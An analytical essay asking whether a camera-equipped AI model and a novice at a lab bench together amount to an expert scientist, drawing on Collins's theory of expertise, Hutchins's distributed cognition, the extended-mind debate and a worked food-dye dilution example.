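# Whether an AI model that sees the bench and a novice who supplies the hands form one expert

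## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A multimodal AI model takes images or video as well as text. With a camera over a laboratory bench, it can follow what a person's hands are doing and tell that person what to do next. Together they may get the work done, although the model has no hands and the person doesn't know how to do the work and may never have held a pipette. Some people conclude that the model and the novice together amount to an expert scientist. Others think the pair resembles an expert only while conditions stay easy. Still others see the model as a coach or a manager, whose skill at coaching (coaching expertise) or experience from another field (referred expertise) differs from the ability to do the work.

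The claim predates the technology it depends on. Sandbrink (2023), writing about biological weapons, expected that multimodal laboratory assistants would make language models better at supporting non-experts in laboratory work. Much of the interest in the claim still comes from biosecurity. The AI company Anthropic added protections to its most advanced model when it could no longer confidently rule out "uplift" to people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from having a model, measured against people without one. But the claim isn't specific to weapons, and a harmless task makes it easier to think about.

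### The argument

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Expert laboratory work takes knowledge of what to do, perception of what is happening on the bench, and hands to act with.
2. A seeing model supplies the knowledge and the perception.
3. A novice supplies the hands.
4. So the pair has what an expert has.

The knowledge half of the second premise has the most support, though even that is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that language models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, goes further and counts models among the tools that can substitute for knowledge people used to acquire over decades of experience. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues against this view on the grounds that instructions have been available for decades, and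 carrying them out also takes the manual skill and knowledge that practitioners have.

The third premise is disputable, though it sounds obvious. An expert's hands have had years of practice that a novice's have not, and the premise leaves open whether that practice matters. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that knowledge, perception and hands still work together when they are split between two parties connected by a camera and spoken instructions. A person working alone can use sight and touch to correct a movement while making it, but the model has to put any correction into words first.

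### Three strengths of the claim

"The pair is an expert" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different ones.

The weakest claim, the result claim, is that the pair gets the result. One clean success at a given task is enough to show that this can happen.

The reliability claim is that the pair gets the result consistently when conditions vary, such as when the equipment is different, a part is faulty, or someone makes an unexpected mistake. Testing this requires changing the conditions on purpose and counting failures as well as successes.

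The expertise claim is that the pair is what the sociologist Harry Collins calls a contributory expert, roughly someone who can competently do the work of a field. This is a claim about what kind of thing the pair is, so a high success rate is not enough to establish it. A dishwasher reliably cleans a wide range of dirty plates, but nobody considers it an expert.

Anyone who accepts the reliability claim must accept the result claim. Getting from there to the expertise claim takes much more argument, and how much more depends on what Collins means.

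### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans start from the idea that people become experts by joining a community and absorbing its ways of talking and acting. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) defines contributory expertise as the ability to engage competently in the practices of a field, and interactional expertise as mastery of its language. An *American Scientist* review of Collins and Evans's book (2008) gives performing experiments in a specialised science as the prototype of contributory expertise. Contributory experts also have interactional expertise, since they need the language to learn their craft. Someone who has the language but none of the practical skills is a "special interactional expert".

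Collins's best example is himself. For more than forty years he followed the physicists who built gravitational-wave detectors, especially intensively in the decade from the mid-1990s. Collins (2016) reports in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that he built no apparatus and did no calculations for them, yet by the late 1990s he could talk to them fluently about technical matters.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reproduce part of an argument that shows how much this fluency involves. In 2000 Collins challenged Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, over whether he could learn enough about noise in the 4-kilometre machines from tests on a 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Most listeners would have stopped there, but Collins asked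 whether the prototype had been running "power-recycled", an arrangement that the large machines would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that some noise could depend on the arrangement, though he put this down to engineering rather than anything fundamental. Collins had taken his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he worked out the follow-up question himself, on the spot.

Collins also passed an imitation game, a version of the Turing test in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. According to the blog post *faking versus making*, physicists set half a dozen questions, and Collins and a physicist both answered from general knowledge without looking anything up. It helped Collins that the organisers, as he and Evans note, banned mathematical questions and edited out signs of personal style. His fluency also had limits. When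 he later tried to work out certain principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he now describes the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

This rests on what Collins and Evans call the separation principle. A community needs both language and practice to build up its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through language alone. Their example is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as completely fluent in speech, though she had been almost totally disabled from birth. Collins thinks computers lack socialisation, the long process of growing into a group, and he rejects the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that they cannot act intelligently because they lack bodies. So a model's lack of hands does not disqualify it from interactional expertise. But the principle also says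 that conversation can teach someone to understand a practice but not to carry it out, which is awkward for the model and the novice. If that is right, a novice who follows spoken instructions does not become skilled by hearing them.

The border between the two kinds of expertise is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they have not settled how to classify peer reviewers and committee members, who mostly talk but plainly contribute. Manual work is also hard to classify. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe laboratories that study past climates, where technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples without needing the theory of the field. Duarte calls these standardised contributions and distinguishes them from contributions that need the field's language, such as interpreting the data. A novice at the bench seems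 much like such a technician, so the claim that the model and the novice form one expert amounts to saying that a fluent talker and a technician together make a scientist.

### Tacit knowledge

Both kinds of expertise depend on tacit knowledge, knowledge that people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Collins divides it into three kinds, and the pair's prospects differ for each. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but for some practical or accidental reason nobody has done so. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person gets it only by being immersed in that group.

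The standard case of the relational kind is the TEA laser, a high-voltage pulsed laser, whose story Collins and Thorne (2026) retell in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Many scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, which was the natural place for it. Their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser tended to copy that group's layout, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept one electrical lead short enough for the laser to work. People could copy the layout without understanding why it worked, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

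Relational knowledge is the easiest of the three for a model to acquire, because it can be written down. Of the pair, only the novice could have somatic knowledge. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte see no reason in principle why a lone person could not pick up mechanical proficiency from enough exposure to proficient performances, but a novice by definition has not had that exposure. On Collins's account, neither the model nor the novice has collective knowledge.

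### Why a text-trained model counted as an interactional expert at best

A language model that learned from text has no practice, so it cannot be a contributory expert. Even interactional expertise, which its fluency suggests, is a generous label by Collins's standard. People who read the journals without mixing with the specialists get what he calls primary source knowledge, which ranks below interactional expertise. Collins points out that a journal can carry papers that professionals ignore but that look like all the others, so an outside reader cannot tell which they are.

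Collins and Thorne apply this to language models. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms in spoken exchanges within small closed groups, while models learn mainly from what people write down afterwards. A related experiment by Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gives the argument some support. They asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun circling a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy to exist, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected a system with so heavy a black hole.

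This is only suggestive. The questions came from one man with decades in the field, the team says writing them took quite a bit of expertise, and the models were older than those of late 2026. Gravitational-wave physics is also a poor stand-in for routine bench work. Collins and Thorne describe molecular biology as "hypernormal", a science with so little disagreement about procedure that progress consists of solving many set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute to it. They add that hypernormal science still rests on tacit knowledge. Even with that caveat, accepting that machines could contribute is a large concession from sceptics, and it covers much of the work people have in mind when they worry about a model paired with a novice.

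### What sight adds

Sight gives the model access to this particular bench. A text-only model depends on the novice's description, and a novice often does not know what is worth describing. The person who set the capacitor on the bench would not have mentioned it, since there was nowhere else to put it. A camera would have shown it, but in the years before anyone wrote about the short lead, a model could have seen the capacitor and had no reason to flag it.

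Sight might do two things for a model, and the first is much better established than the second. It lets the model compare what is happening with what it has learned should happen. In time, it might also let the model learn as apprentices do, from talk and action together. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) suggested that models might acquire something like a child's early socialisation if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough, and thought this was no longer beyond the reach of future technology. Collins and Thorne imagine a model that sits among specialists and picks up their understanding as Collins did. They expect that it would still lack, as Collins did, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. A camera over a novice's bench provides even less than that, because the only person in view is the novice, who has nothing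 to teach the model.

### A worked example: dye dilutions

Suppose an AI model watches through a camera and talks a novice through diluting food dye with water in six tubes, each half as strong as the one before. After *n* transfers, the concentration should be the starting concentration divided by 2ⁿ. An instrument then measures how much light the dye in each tube absorbs, which gives the dye's concentration.

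| Step | Who perceives | Who decides | Who moves | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying out the tubes | Model and novice | Model gives the order | Novice | Model counts tubes and reads labels |
| Setting the pipette | Novice; model too, if the dial faces the camera | Model gives the volume | Novice | Whoever can read the dial |
| Transferring liquid | Novice feels the plunger; model has the outside view | Novice sets speed and pressure; model can call for a repeat | Novice | Model, for gross errors |
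| Mixing | Both see the colour even out | Model says when to stop | Novice | Model, by colour |
| Measuring | Instrument | Model accepts the series or asks for another | Novice loads the tubes | Instrument, against a solution of known strength |

The argument looks good for most of the table. The model holds the plan and keeps count, and if the novice skips a tube, it can say so at once. The argument is harder to make for the transfer. Suppose the novice lets the plunger up a little too fast each time and moves 5% too little liquid. The shortfall is probably too small to see on video, and a novice does not know what a good stroke feels like. Each tube then has about 48.7% of the strength of the one before instead of 50%, and by the sixth the dye is about 14% too weak. The readings still fall in a smooth series, so a model that checked only for irregularities would accept them. The error shows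 up only in a comparison with a solution of known strength, and somebody has to think of making that comparison.

For this task, one dilution series within, say, 5% of the target values would confirm the result claim. To confirm the reliability claim, the model and novice would have to be just as accurate when the pipette delivers slightly less than its dial shows, or when the novice's arm blocks the camera, without anyone rewriting the instructions in between. The expertise claim requires abilities the task doesn't test, such as recognizing that a dilution series is the wrong way to answer the question, or defending the choice to others in the field. Ten perfect series would be no evidence of these abilities, since a good technician can produce such series without speaking the field's language at all.

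## The case that the pair is an expert

People who hold that the pair is an expert argue that a system can have a skill that none of its parts has. They can therefore accept that the model has never held a pipette and that the novice couldn't say what a dilution series is for. The idea is older than language models, and the best evidence for it comes from ships and aircraft.

### A ship's position and a cockpit's memory

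In the 1980s the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went aboard US Navy ships to study how individuals think at work, and ended up studying teams. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, describes the work of the navigation bridge. At sea, one person can usually do the navigating. Near a harbour the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team works out the ship's position every few minutes:

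1. Bearing takers on the two sides of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off each one's direction as a three-digit number.
2. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter turns each number back into a direction and draws it as a line on the chart.
4. Three lines cross to form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.

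Nobody in this chain does the whole calculation. A direction becomes a number on a scale, then a spoken word, then an entry in a log, then a pencil line. Hutchins counts these conversions as computation, whether each happens in someone's head or on paper. The team as a whole does the computing, and its performance depends on its organisation as well as its members.

The cockpit has fewer people and more equipment. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows one task on an MD-80 airliner coming in to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which changes with the plane's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

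About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a panel and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with everything retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them, and both slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other checks the speed and moves the handle.

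By that stage the pilots only have to see that a needle is close to a marker, without recalling or even reading a number. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the speed bug a memory aid, as people usually do, because it doesn't improve the pilots' memories. In his view, the cockpit remembers the speeds. His reason for drawing the boundary there is practical. Most of the process happens outside the pilots, so even a complete theory of human memory would leave most of it unexplained. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh make the general point that a cognitive process is defined by how its elements work together, wherever they are.

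### The dye task in Hutchins's terms

The food-dye dilution fits this description well. The model's plan becomes a spoken instruction, then a setting on the pipette, then a volume of liquid, then a colour, then a camera image, which the model uses to choose the next instruction. The row of tubes partly serves the purpose of the speed card, since a glance at it shows how far the series has got. On final approach, the pilot flying has little visual attention to spare, so the other pilot watches the speed and calls out any error. The model likewise talks to the novice, who is busy watching the pipette tip.

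Hutchins's method also shows where the pair is weak. On the ship, one bad bearing makes the triangle on the chart visibly larger, so plotting the position exposes the error. The dye task has no built-in check like this, so the novice's 5% shortfall goes unnoticed unless someone adds a check.

There is also a limit to what this argument can prove. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that distributed cognition is a perspective on all cognition and makes no empirical claim. Any cognitive process, even one inside a single brain, looks distributed at some scale. So the pair certainly counts as a distributed cognitive system, but so do two people lost in a wood with a map. Calling the pair a system justifies asking how well it performs as a whole, but doesn't answer that question.

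### The notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a stronger claim in *The extended mind* (1998). They argue that something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would call cognitive if it happened inside the head. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the mind, but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit.

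From processes they move to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They list four features that make the case convincing, and the pair has some of them:

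1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant. A novice who waits for the model before every step also meets this condition, but perhaps only for an afternoon. Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a belief if he were using a guidebook once, and a first-time user of the model is closer to a tourist with a guidebook. Someone who had worked with the same model every day for a year would be a better candidate.
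2. Otto can get at the information without difficulty. The pair mostly meets this condition, and the camera helps, because the novice doesn't have to know what to ask. A slow link need not matter for an address. It matters more for a hand movement that is over before the correction arrives.
3. Otto automatically accepts what the notebook says. The novice probably does the same with the model, but for a bad reason: a novice can't tell a good instruction from a poor one.
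4. Otto consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. The pair fails this condition, since the novice has never considered most of what the model knows. Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that belief requires it.

The third condition, automatic trust, causes the most trouble. According to a review in NDPR (2018), a journal of philosophy reviews, Isaac Record and Boaz Miller argue that responsible drivers don't automatically trust their phone's directions. They check them against the road, especially when a lot is at stake. By the same reasoning, a trained scientist would check the model more than a novice would, and so would meet the condition less well. That makes the condition an odd basis for a claim about expertise.

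J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, whose paper the same review discusses, would also require the user to have independent grounds for thinking the source reliable. Comparing the finished dilutions with a known solution could provide such grounds, if the novice knew to do it and could interpret the result, but asking the model whether it is reliable would be circular.

Even a novice who met every condition would have gained mainly beliefs, and bench work also takes know-how. Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, try to cover both by arguing that the knowledge and know-how behind an intentional action need not lie wholly in the head. One of their examples is a version of Otto who drives from New York to Los Angeles with the route in his notebook. He intends the whole journey, though he hasn't memorized all of it. But he already knows how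 to drive, so he needs the notebook for directions such as staying on Interstate 70, not for keeping the car in its lane. The novice with the plunger lacks something closer to Otto's driving skill than to the route.

The extended mind theory also starts from a single organism and concerns how far that organism's cognition reaches, as Hutchins points out. If the argument works for the bench, it shows that the novice has become an expert whose mind includes the model, not that the two form an expert together. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard makes the similar point in the *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* that knowledge gained with other people's help can still belong to one individual. Arguing that the pair itself is the expert requires a theory of group knowledge.

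### Know-how that belongs to a group

Ordinary speakers credit groups with skills that no member has. In *Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity*, Habgood-Coote describes a case in which NASA splits the building of a space shuttle among specialists who know nothing of each other's tasks. Jenkins and colleagues put a very similar case to 116 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 6.48 that the group knew how to do the job, 3.10 that any one member did, and 1.68 that every member did.

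A chapter by Orestis Palermos and Deborah Tollefsen argues, according to the summary in Palermos's *Group Know-How* (2016), that a group's know-how can't always be reduced to that of its members. Habgood-Coote restates their account as two conditions. The group must be able to do the task responsibly, by reliably applying the standards that belong to it, and it must have this ability because its members form a distributed cognitive system. Pino (2021), in *Group (epistemic) competence*, explains the second condition. Members continually adjust to one another, and each restricts what the others do, so together they can regularly reach ends that they would reach only by luck if they acted alone.

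A novice and a model that sees the bench can meet the second condition, because the novice's actions and the model's output affect each other. A novice with printed instructions doesn't meet it, because the instructions stay the same whatever happens on the bench. This is the best reason to think that sight changes what kind of thing the pair is, as well as making the model better informed.

To meet the first condition, the pair must act responsibly, which on this account means noticing and correcting departures from the standard. A pair that accepts an evenly fading but inaccurate dye series fails to do this, but one that decides without prompting to measure a tube against a known solution has a good claim to meeting the condition.

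Birch (2018), in *Joint know-how*, sets conditions on each partner separately, with examples such as two people rowing together. Each must do their own part in a way that helps the other coordinate, and each must be able to predict, monitor and adjust to what the other does so as to avert failure. Applied to the bench, the conditions come out unevenly:

| Condition | The novice and the model | Met? |
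|---|---|---|
| The novice can do the manual part, and do it in a way the model can follow | Can hold tubes up to the camera and announce each step, but may not do the step well | Partly |
| The novice can adjust to the model and head off its failures | Can ask it to repeat or slow down, but can't recognise most wrong instructions | Barely |
| The model can instruct in a way the novice can follow | Can give one short instruction at a time and wait | Yes |
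| The model can adjust to the novice and head off failures | Can do so for mistakes that the camera shows in time | Partly |
| The two can work under the same conditions | Both need good light, a clear view and little noise | Usually |

The pair falls short of an expert mostly because of what the novice lacks. This is hard to fix without training, and training would mean that the person was no longer a novice.

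Kallestrup raises a related objection. He accepts that a group may know something its members don't, but holds that its competence consists only of the members' competences and the way the group arranges them. On this view, if neither member can control a plunger, the pair can't either. Defenders can answer that the arrangement contributes a lot to the pair's competence. If a novice naturally releases the plunger too fast and the model slows them down on every stroke, the novice works at the right speed because of the pairing. This answer is sound where the model can see the fault, but it doesn't help with the small shortfall in the dye task.

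Habgood-Coote reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction, arguing that a group knows how to do something only if its members between them know how to do the parts. If NASA fired its chemists, it would no longer know how to build a shuttle. A pair in which nobody can pipette also lacks a necessary skill, though one that may be easier to supply.

The theories also differ in how much they establish about a pair that meets their conditions. Habgood-Coote thinks we say that someone knows how to do something in order to predict success and decide whom to rely on, and he applies the phrase even to tasks as simple as typing in a key code. Saying that the pair has know-how in this sense is close to saying that it is reliable. Pino defends group competence against Kallestrup but doesn't equate competence with expertise, because expertise may also require social recognition. So group know-how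 gives the pair's defenders their best argument, but it mostly supports the claim that the pair is reliable.

### Whether the crews are a fair comparison

The success of Hutchins's crews is much of the reason for taking these theories seriously, but the crew members had a good deal in common. Seifert and Hutchins found in *Learning from Error* that navigation teams made surprisingly many mistakes and caught virtually all of them before the mistakes left the team. To catch a mistake, a person needs access to it, spare attention, and enough knowledge to see that something is wrong. It also helps when people see the same information from different perspectives. A bearing taker may report a number without thinking about what it means, while the plotter has to turn it back into a direction and so may notice that it is impossible.

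Team members gain the knowledge through their Navy careers, apparently without anyone having planned it. Newcomers start by taking bearings and move on to plotting, the same order in which information moves through the team, so whoever receives a bad number has probably done the job that produced it. In one episode, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could continue and still return to harbour by 1600. He measured four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance, forgetting that the ship also had to get back. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching saw what he had done and explained why it couldn't work.

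A model that sees the bench could play the quartermaster's part and catch the novice's mistakes, at least the visible ones, but the novice can't check the model in the same way. There is therefore a good chance that the novice will carry out a wrong instruction. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team's work and stays out of the calculations. The model fits this role poorly because it also wrote the plan, and an evaluator is useful partly because he has no other job. A second model that only watched would restore some of this separation, although two copies of one model might well miss the same mistakes.

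Defenders can fairly reply that the navigation teams always included novices. Seifert and Hutchins treat this as unavoidable, since experienced people leave and their replacements have to learn on the job. But the Navy gives newcomers the simplest jobs and surrounds them with people who have already done them. At the bench, the novice does all the manual work, which may be the hardest part, and no one else there has ever done it.

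The institution matters too. Federal regulations or airline policy require nearly everything the pilots do with their speeds. In more than 100 flights as an observer, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set them. Someone else had worked out the numbers and printed the cards. Standardised training had taught both pilots what the numbers should look like, so a pilot who set a speed far too low for the plane's weight had some chance of noticing.

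A laboratory could adopt much of this structure. Clear labels, checklists and a standard solution in every rack would make the pair more reliable, probably by a lot. But the competent system would then include the people who wrote the checklists and prepared the standard, and they are experts in the ordinary sense. Hutchins sets a system's boundaries by the density of information flow. This supports treating the model and the novice as one system while they work, but it doesn't justify leaving out the people who set up the bench.

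### Coupling and composition

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the whole approach. They argue that a thing can influence a process continuously without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, but the bending happens only in the strip. In the same way, they say, Otto's notebook affects his thinking without being part of it. They also argue that cognition works on representations with "non-derived content", meaning that doesn't depend on anyone having assigned it. Ink marks don't have such content because they mean only what people use them to mean.

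Aizawa supports the view with a story about two students, which the NDPR review retells. Opie studies for an exam and gets 92. Otis skips the course, secretly consults note cards and also gets 92. Otis protests that his cards were always available, easy to use and automatically trusted, so they were part of his mind. The professor fails him anyway. Most people would do the same, and for the same reason they would hesitate to call a novice with an earpiece a chemist.

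In *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central*, Ongaro, Hardman and Deschenaux (2022) argue that no experiment could settle which definition of the mental is right, and that cognitive science can do without one, as biology does without an exact definition of life. This is reasonable advice for scientists choosing what to study, but it is less useful here because the disagreement is about what to call the pair.

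Two other replies make a stronger case for the pair. The first is that a language model can often answer a question nobody anticipated, while Otis is lost if a question isn't on his cards. Philosophers also dispute whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own. The second is that exams have unusual rules, as the review notes, because they exist to find out what a student can do without help. Outside the classroom, people often care only about the result. This second reply supports the result claim but barely affects Aizawa's argument about the expertise claim.

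Even Adams concedes that knowledge may extend beyond one head when people act on a joint intention, because what each intends depends partly on what is in the others' heads. Ongaro and colleagues think this is the most important kind of extension and needs mutual trust and a shared goal. A novice can trust a model and want the result it has been asked to help produce. It is much less clear whether the model trusts the novice or wants anything, so the concession gives more support to treating two people as one expert than to treating a novice and a model that way.

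In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert offers a simpler explanation of the same facts. He argues that human thinking depends heavily on tools, but that the tools are not part of it. If everything useful counted as part of the mind, the mind would include much of the world. He also notes that notebooks lack detailed features of human memory, such as our tendency to remember things better when we produced them ourselves.

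Clark and Chalmers answer much of this. They focus on the part the notebook plays in guiding action, so differences of detail matter little to them. They say a tool needs only to be reliably available, not permanently attached, since brains also lose abilities temporarily in sleep or drunkenness. And they think it needlessly complicated to explain Otto's walk to the museum by his beliefs about his notebook, when one can say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street.

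The last argument is persuasive for Otto, but it counts against treating the pair as one expert. When a dilution comes out wrong, it helps to know whether the model gave the wrong volume or the novice misread the dial, because the remedies are different. Rupert's description of a novice with very good support preserves that distinction, which is lost when an explanation mentions only "the pair".

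His description doesn't quite fit a model with a camera, however. Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg, also in the collection reviewed in NDPR, sort these cases by feedback. They call a person's thinking embedded in its surroundings when the person's actions have little or no effect on the resource, and extended when feedback runs reliably in both directions. By that measure, the thinking of a novice who follows a printed protocol is embedded. With a model that watches every step, the novice's thinking comes close to being extended, though how close depends on how much the camera misses.

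Recent work on language models suggests that proponents of the extended mind don't count every connection as an extension. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of short passages from 58 of his publications, nearly a million words in all. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model along with the question. Clark helped invent the Otto example, and the database resembles Otto's notebook, with the model in Otto's place. Yet the paper concludes that the system doesn't qualify as an extended one. Its case differs from the bench because it concerns what belongs to a model rather than to a person or a pair. But if a model and its own database can fail to form an extended system, we shouldn't assume that a model and an unfamiliar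 novice form one.

Rupert and his opponents both predict that the novice will perform worse at the bench without the model, so counting successful dilutions can't settle their dispute. The expertise claim depends on which side is right, but the result claim and the reliability claim don't.

### Giere's halfway position

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepts Hutchins's work but not everything that people build on it. In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), he agrees that much of science runs on distributed cognitive systems, in which people and instruments together produce results that no person could produce alone. But he denies that these systems have minds or know anything, and attributes the knowledge to the people in them. Palermos takes the opposite view in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, treating research teams as agents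 that can have knowledge in their own right.

Giere's position fits a research team well but the pair less well. In a team, the instruments and the division of labour produce the result, and the scientists know it and can answer for it, each relying on the others for some of the details. Suppose the pair's dye series comes out right. The novice may know this from the model's report or the instrument's reading, but doesn't know why the method works or what would have shown that it had failed. The model may be able to explain both, but on Giere's view it is part of the equipment. The pair would then have done an expert's work on that occasion without including an expert.

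## The case that the pair is not an expert

Harry Collins would agree with Giere that the pair contains no expert, but for a different reason. Giere's reason concerns who knows the result, while Collins holds that people become experts through socialisation in a community of practitioners. The novice has never belonged to a laboratory and the model has never belonged to any community, so if Collins is right, connecting the two with a camera can't produce expertise.

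### Where expertise comes from

Collins reverses the usual picture by treating the group as the atom and the person as a molecule built from many groups, such as English speakers, physicists and cricketers. On this view, expertise doesn't depend on rarity, so speaking English is an expertise even in England, where nobody counts it as one because everybody has it. Collins told Richards in *Artifictional Intelligence*, an interview about his 2018 book of that name, that the builders of AI try to reproduce the brain even though human intelligence is essentially collective.

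Collins's best evidence comes from imitation games. When blind people pretended to be sighted, they did far better than sighted people who pretended to be blind, by 86% to 13%. Blind people spend their whole lives talking with the sighted, while most sighted people rarely talk with the blind. The groups were small, but immersion is the obvious explanation for such a large gap. In the game Collins passed, seven of the nine judges couldn't tell him from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

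However, these tests assess conversation, and a blind person who passes as sighted still can't see. For practical skill, Collins relies on case studies such as that of the TEA laser, in which scientists learned a working layout from the group that already used it.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins divides socialisation into three stages. A child learns at home to speak and to tell truth from falsehood, then learns at school to write and to use some technical ideas. Later, they may learn a specialist's language and skills at university or in an apprenticeship. The novice has been through the first two stages. According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the second, with the material on the internet.

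So it isn't quite fair to describe the pair as two unsocialised parts. Neither has served an apprenticeship, but a defender could say that they fit together rather well, since the novice has an ordinary adult's common sense and the model has the specialist's vocabulary. If a normal upbringing plus the specialist literature could replace an apprenticeship, however, any patient adult with a good library could become a chemist without entering a laboratory. The defender's best answer is that the model, unlike a library, can watch and reply. How much that matters depends on what a person and a machine each contribute when they work together, which Collins and Andy Clark debated well before anyone could test the question with a language model.

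### Dovetails, fingers and a cat

In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, Collins, Clark and Shrager (2008) debate *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, the book in which Clark argues that pens, paper and software can become part of the system that does a person's thinking.

Collins concedes that minds extend into tools, and he enjoys Clark's evidence that brains adapt easily. In one experiment, person A sits behind person B. An experimenter uses A's hand to tap B's nose while tapping A's nose in the same rhythm, and after a minute or two A feels as though their own nose is two feet long. Collins and his colleagues tried this and gave up. The brain's flexibility fits Collins's view that a person can become fluent in a community's language with almost any kind of body.

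Collins objects to Clark's word "dovetailing" because each half of a dovetail joint fits the other. Collins can adapt to his computer, but it can't adapt to him, and neither could Clark's cat. Whenever something goes wrong between Collins and the computer, he has to repair it. He thinks people who talk as if the relation were equal misunderstand what is special about humans.

Clark accepts the asymmetry but denies that it matters. He says nobody deliberately designed the fit between brains and tools. Brains adapt to tools, and over time tools adapt to brains because people copy the ones that suit them. He also finds the same asymmetry within a single person. Clark would still be himself without his visual cortex, yet while it works it is part of his mind. Similarly, he can put a plaster on his finger, but his finger can't repair him. If an agent already consists of parts with such unequal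 relations, an unequal relation to a computer is no reason to exclude the computer.

Collins replies that any account of the agent must explain why one side always does the repairing. He invents the "squark" as a placeholder for whatever undiscovered thing might explain this, though he says he doesn't really want to posit one. Clark sees no reason to look for one. He seems right, since wholes often stand in unequal relations to their parts, and explaining this doesn't require new physics.

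Shrager instead objects to Collins's accusation that cognitive psychologists overlooked society, pointing out that Lev Vygotsky built a theory of cognition around culture early in the twentieth century. Collins had also emphasised the failure to build intelligent machines. Shrager calls this weak evidence against the theories behind them, just as the lack of a quantum computer at the time was no evidence against quantum mechanics. Collins apologises for the accusation about society but keeps his main point, that no computer will act intelligent until people learn to bring it up like a baby and make it interact like an adult, putting as much into a relationship as it takes out. Shrager says he agrees completely.

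### Who repairs whom

Clark and Collins both assume a capable person at the centre. Clark can tell when his finger is bleeding, and Collins notices when his computer has done something silly. A novice may not make the repairs. Suppose the model in the dye task gives a volume twice as large as it should be. A technician would probably notice that the tube was too full and stop, but a novice would not know how full it should be. Trials with novices suggest that they miss a model's errors.

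Novices can notice things that a model misses, though. Collins and Thorne changed the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models still advised switching. Collins and Thorne also asked 14 people and set aside four replies, two that gave no reasons and two that argued about the original puzzle. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

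None of those ten needed special training to see this, so a novice should be able to repair mistakes of the same kind. If the model asks for the third tube just after the novice has knocked it on the floor, the novice will notice the mistake. But common sense isn't enough when spotting a mistake takes some chemistry, and in a dilution those mistakes probably matter more. The result for the models is also out of date, since the test was run in April 2025 and Collins and Thorne themselves expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two.

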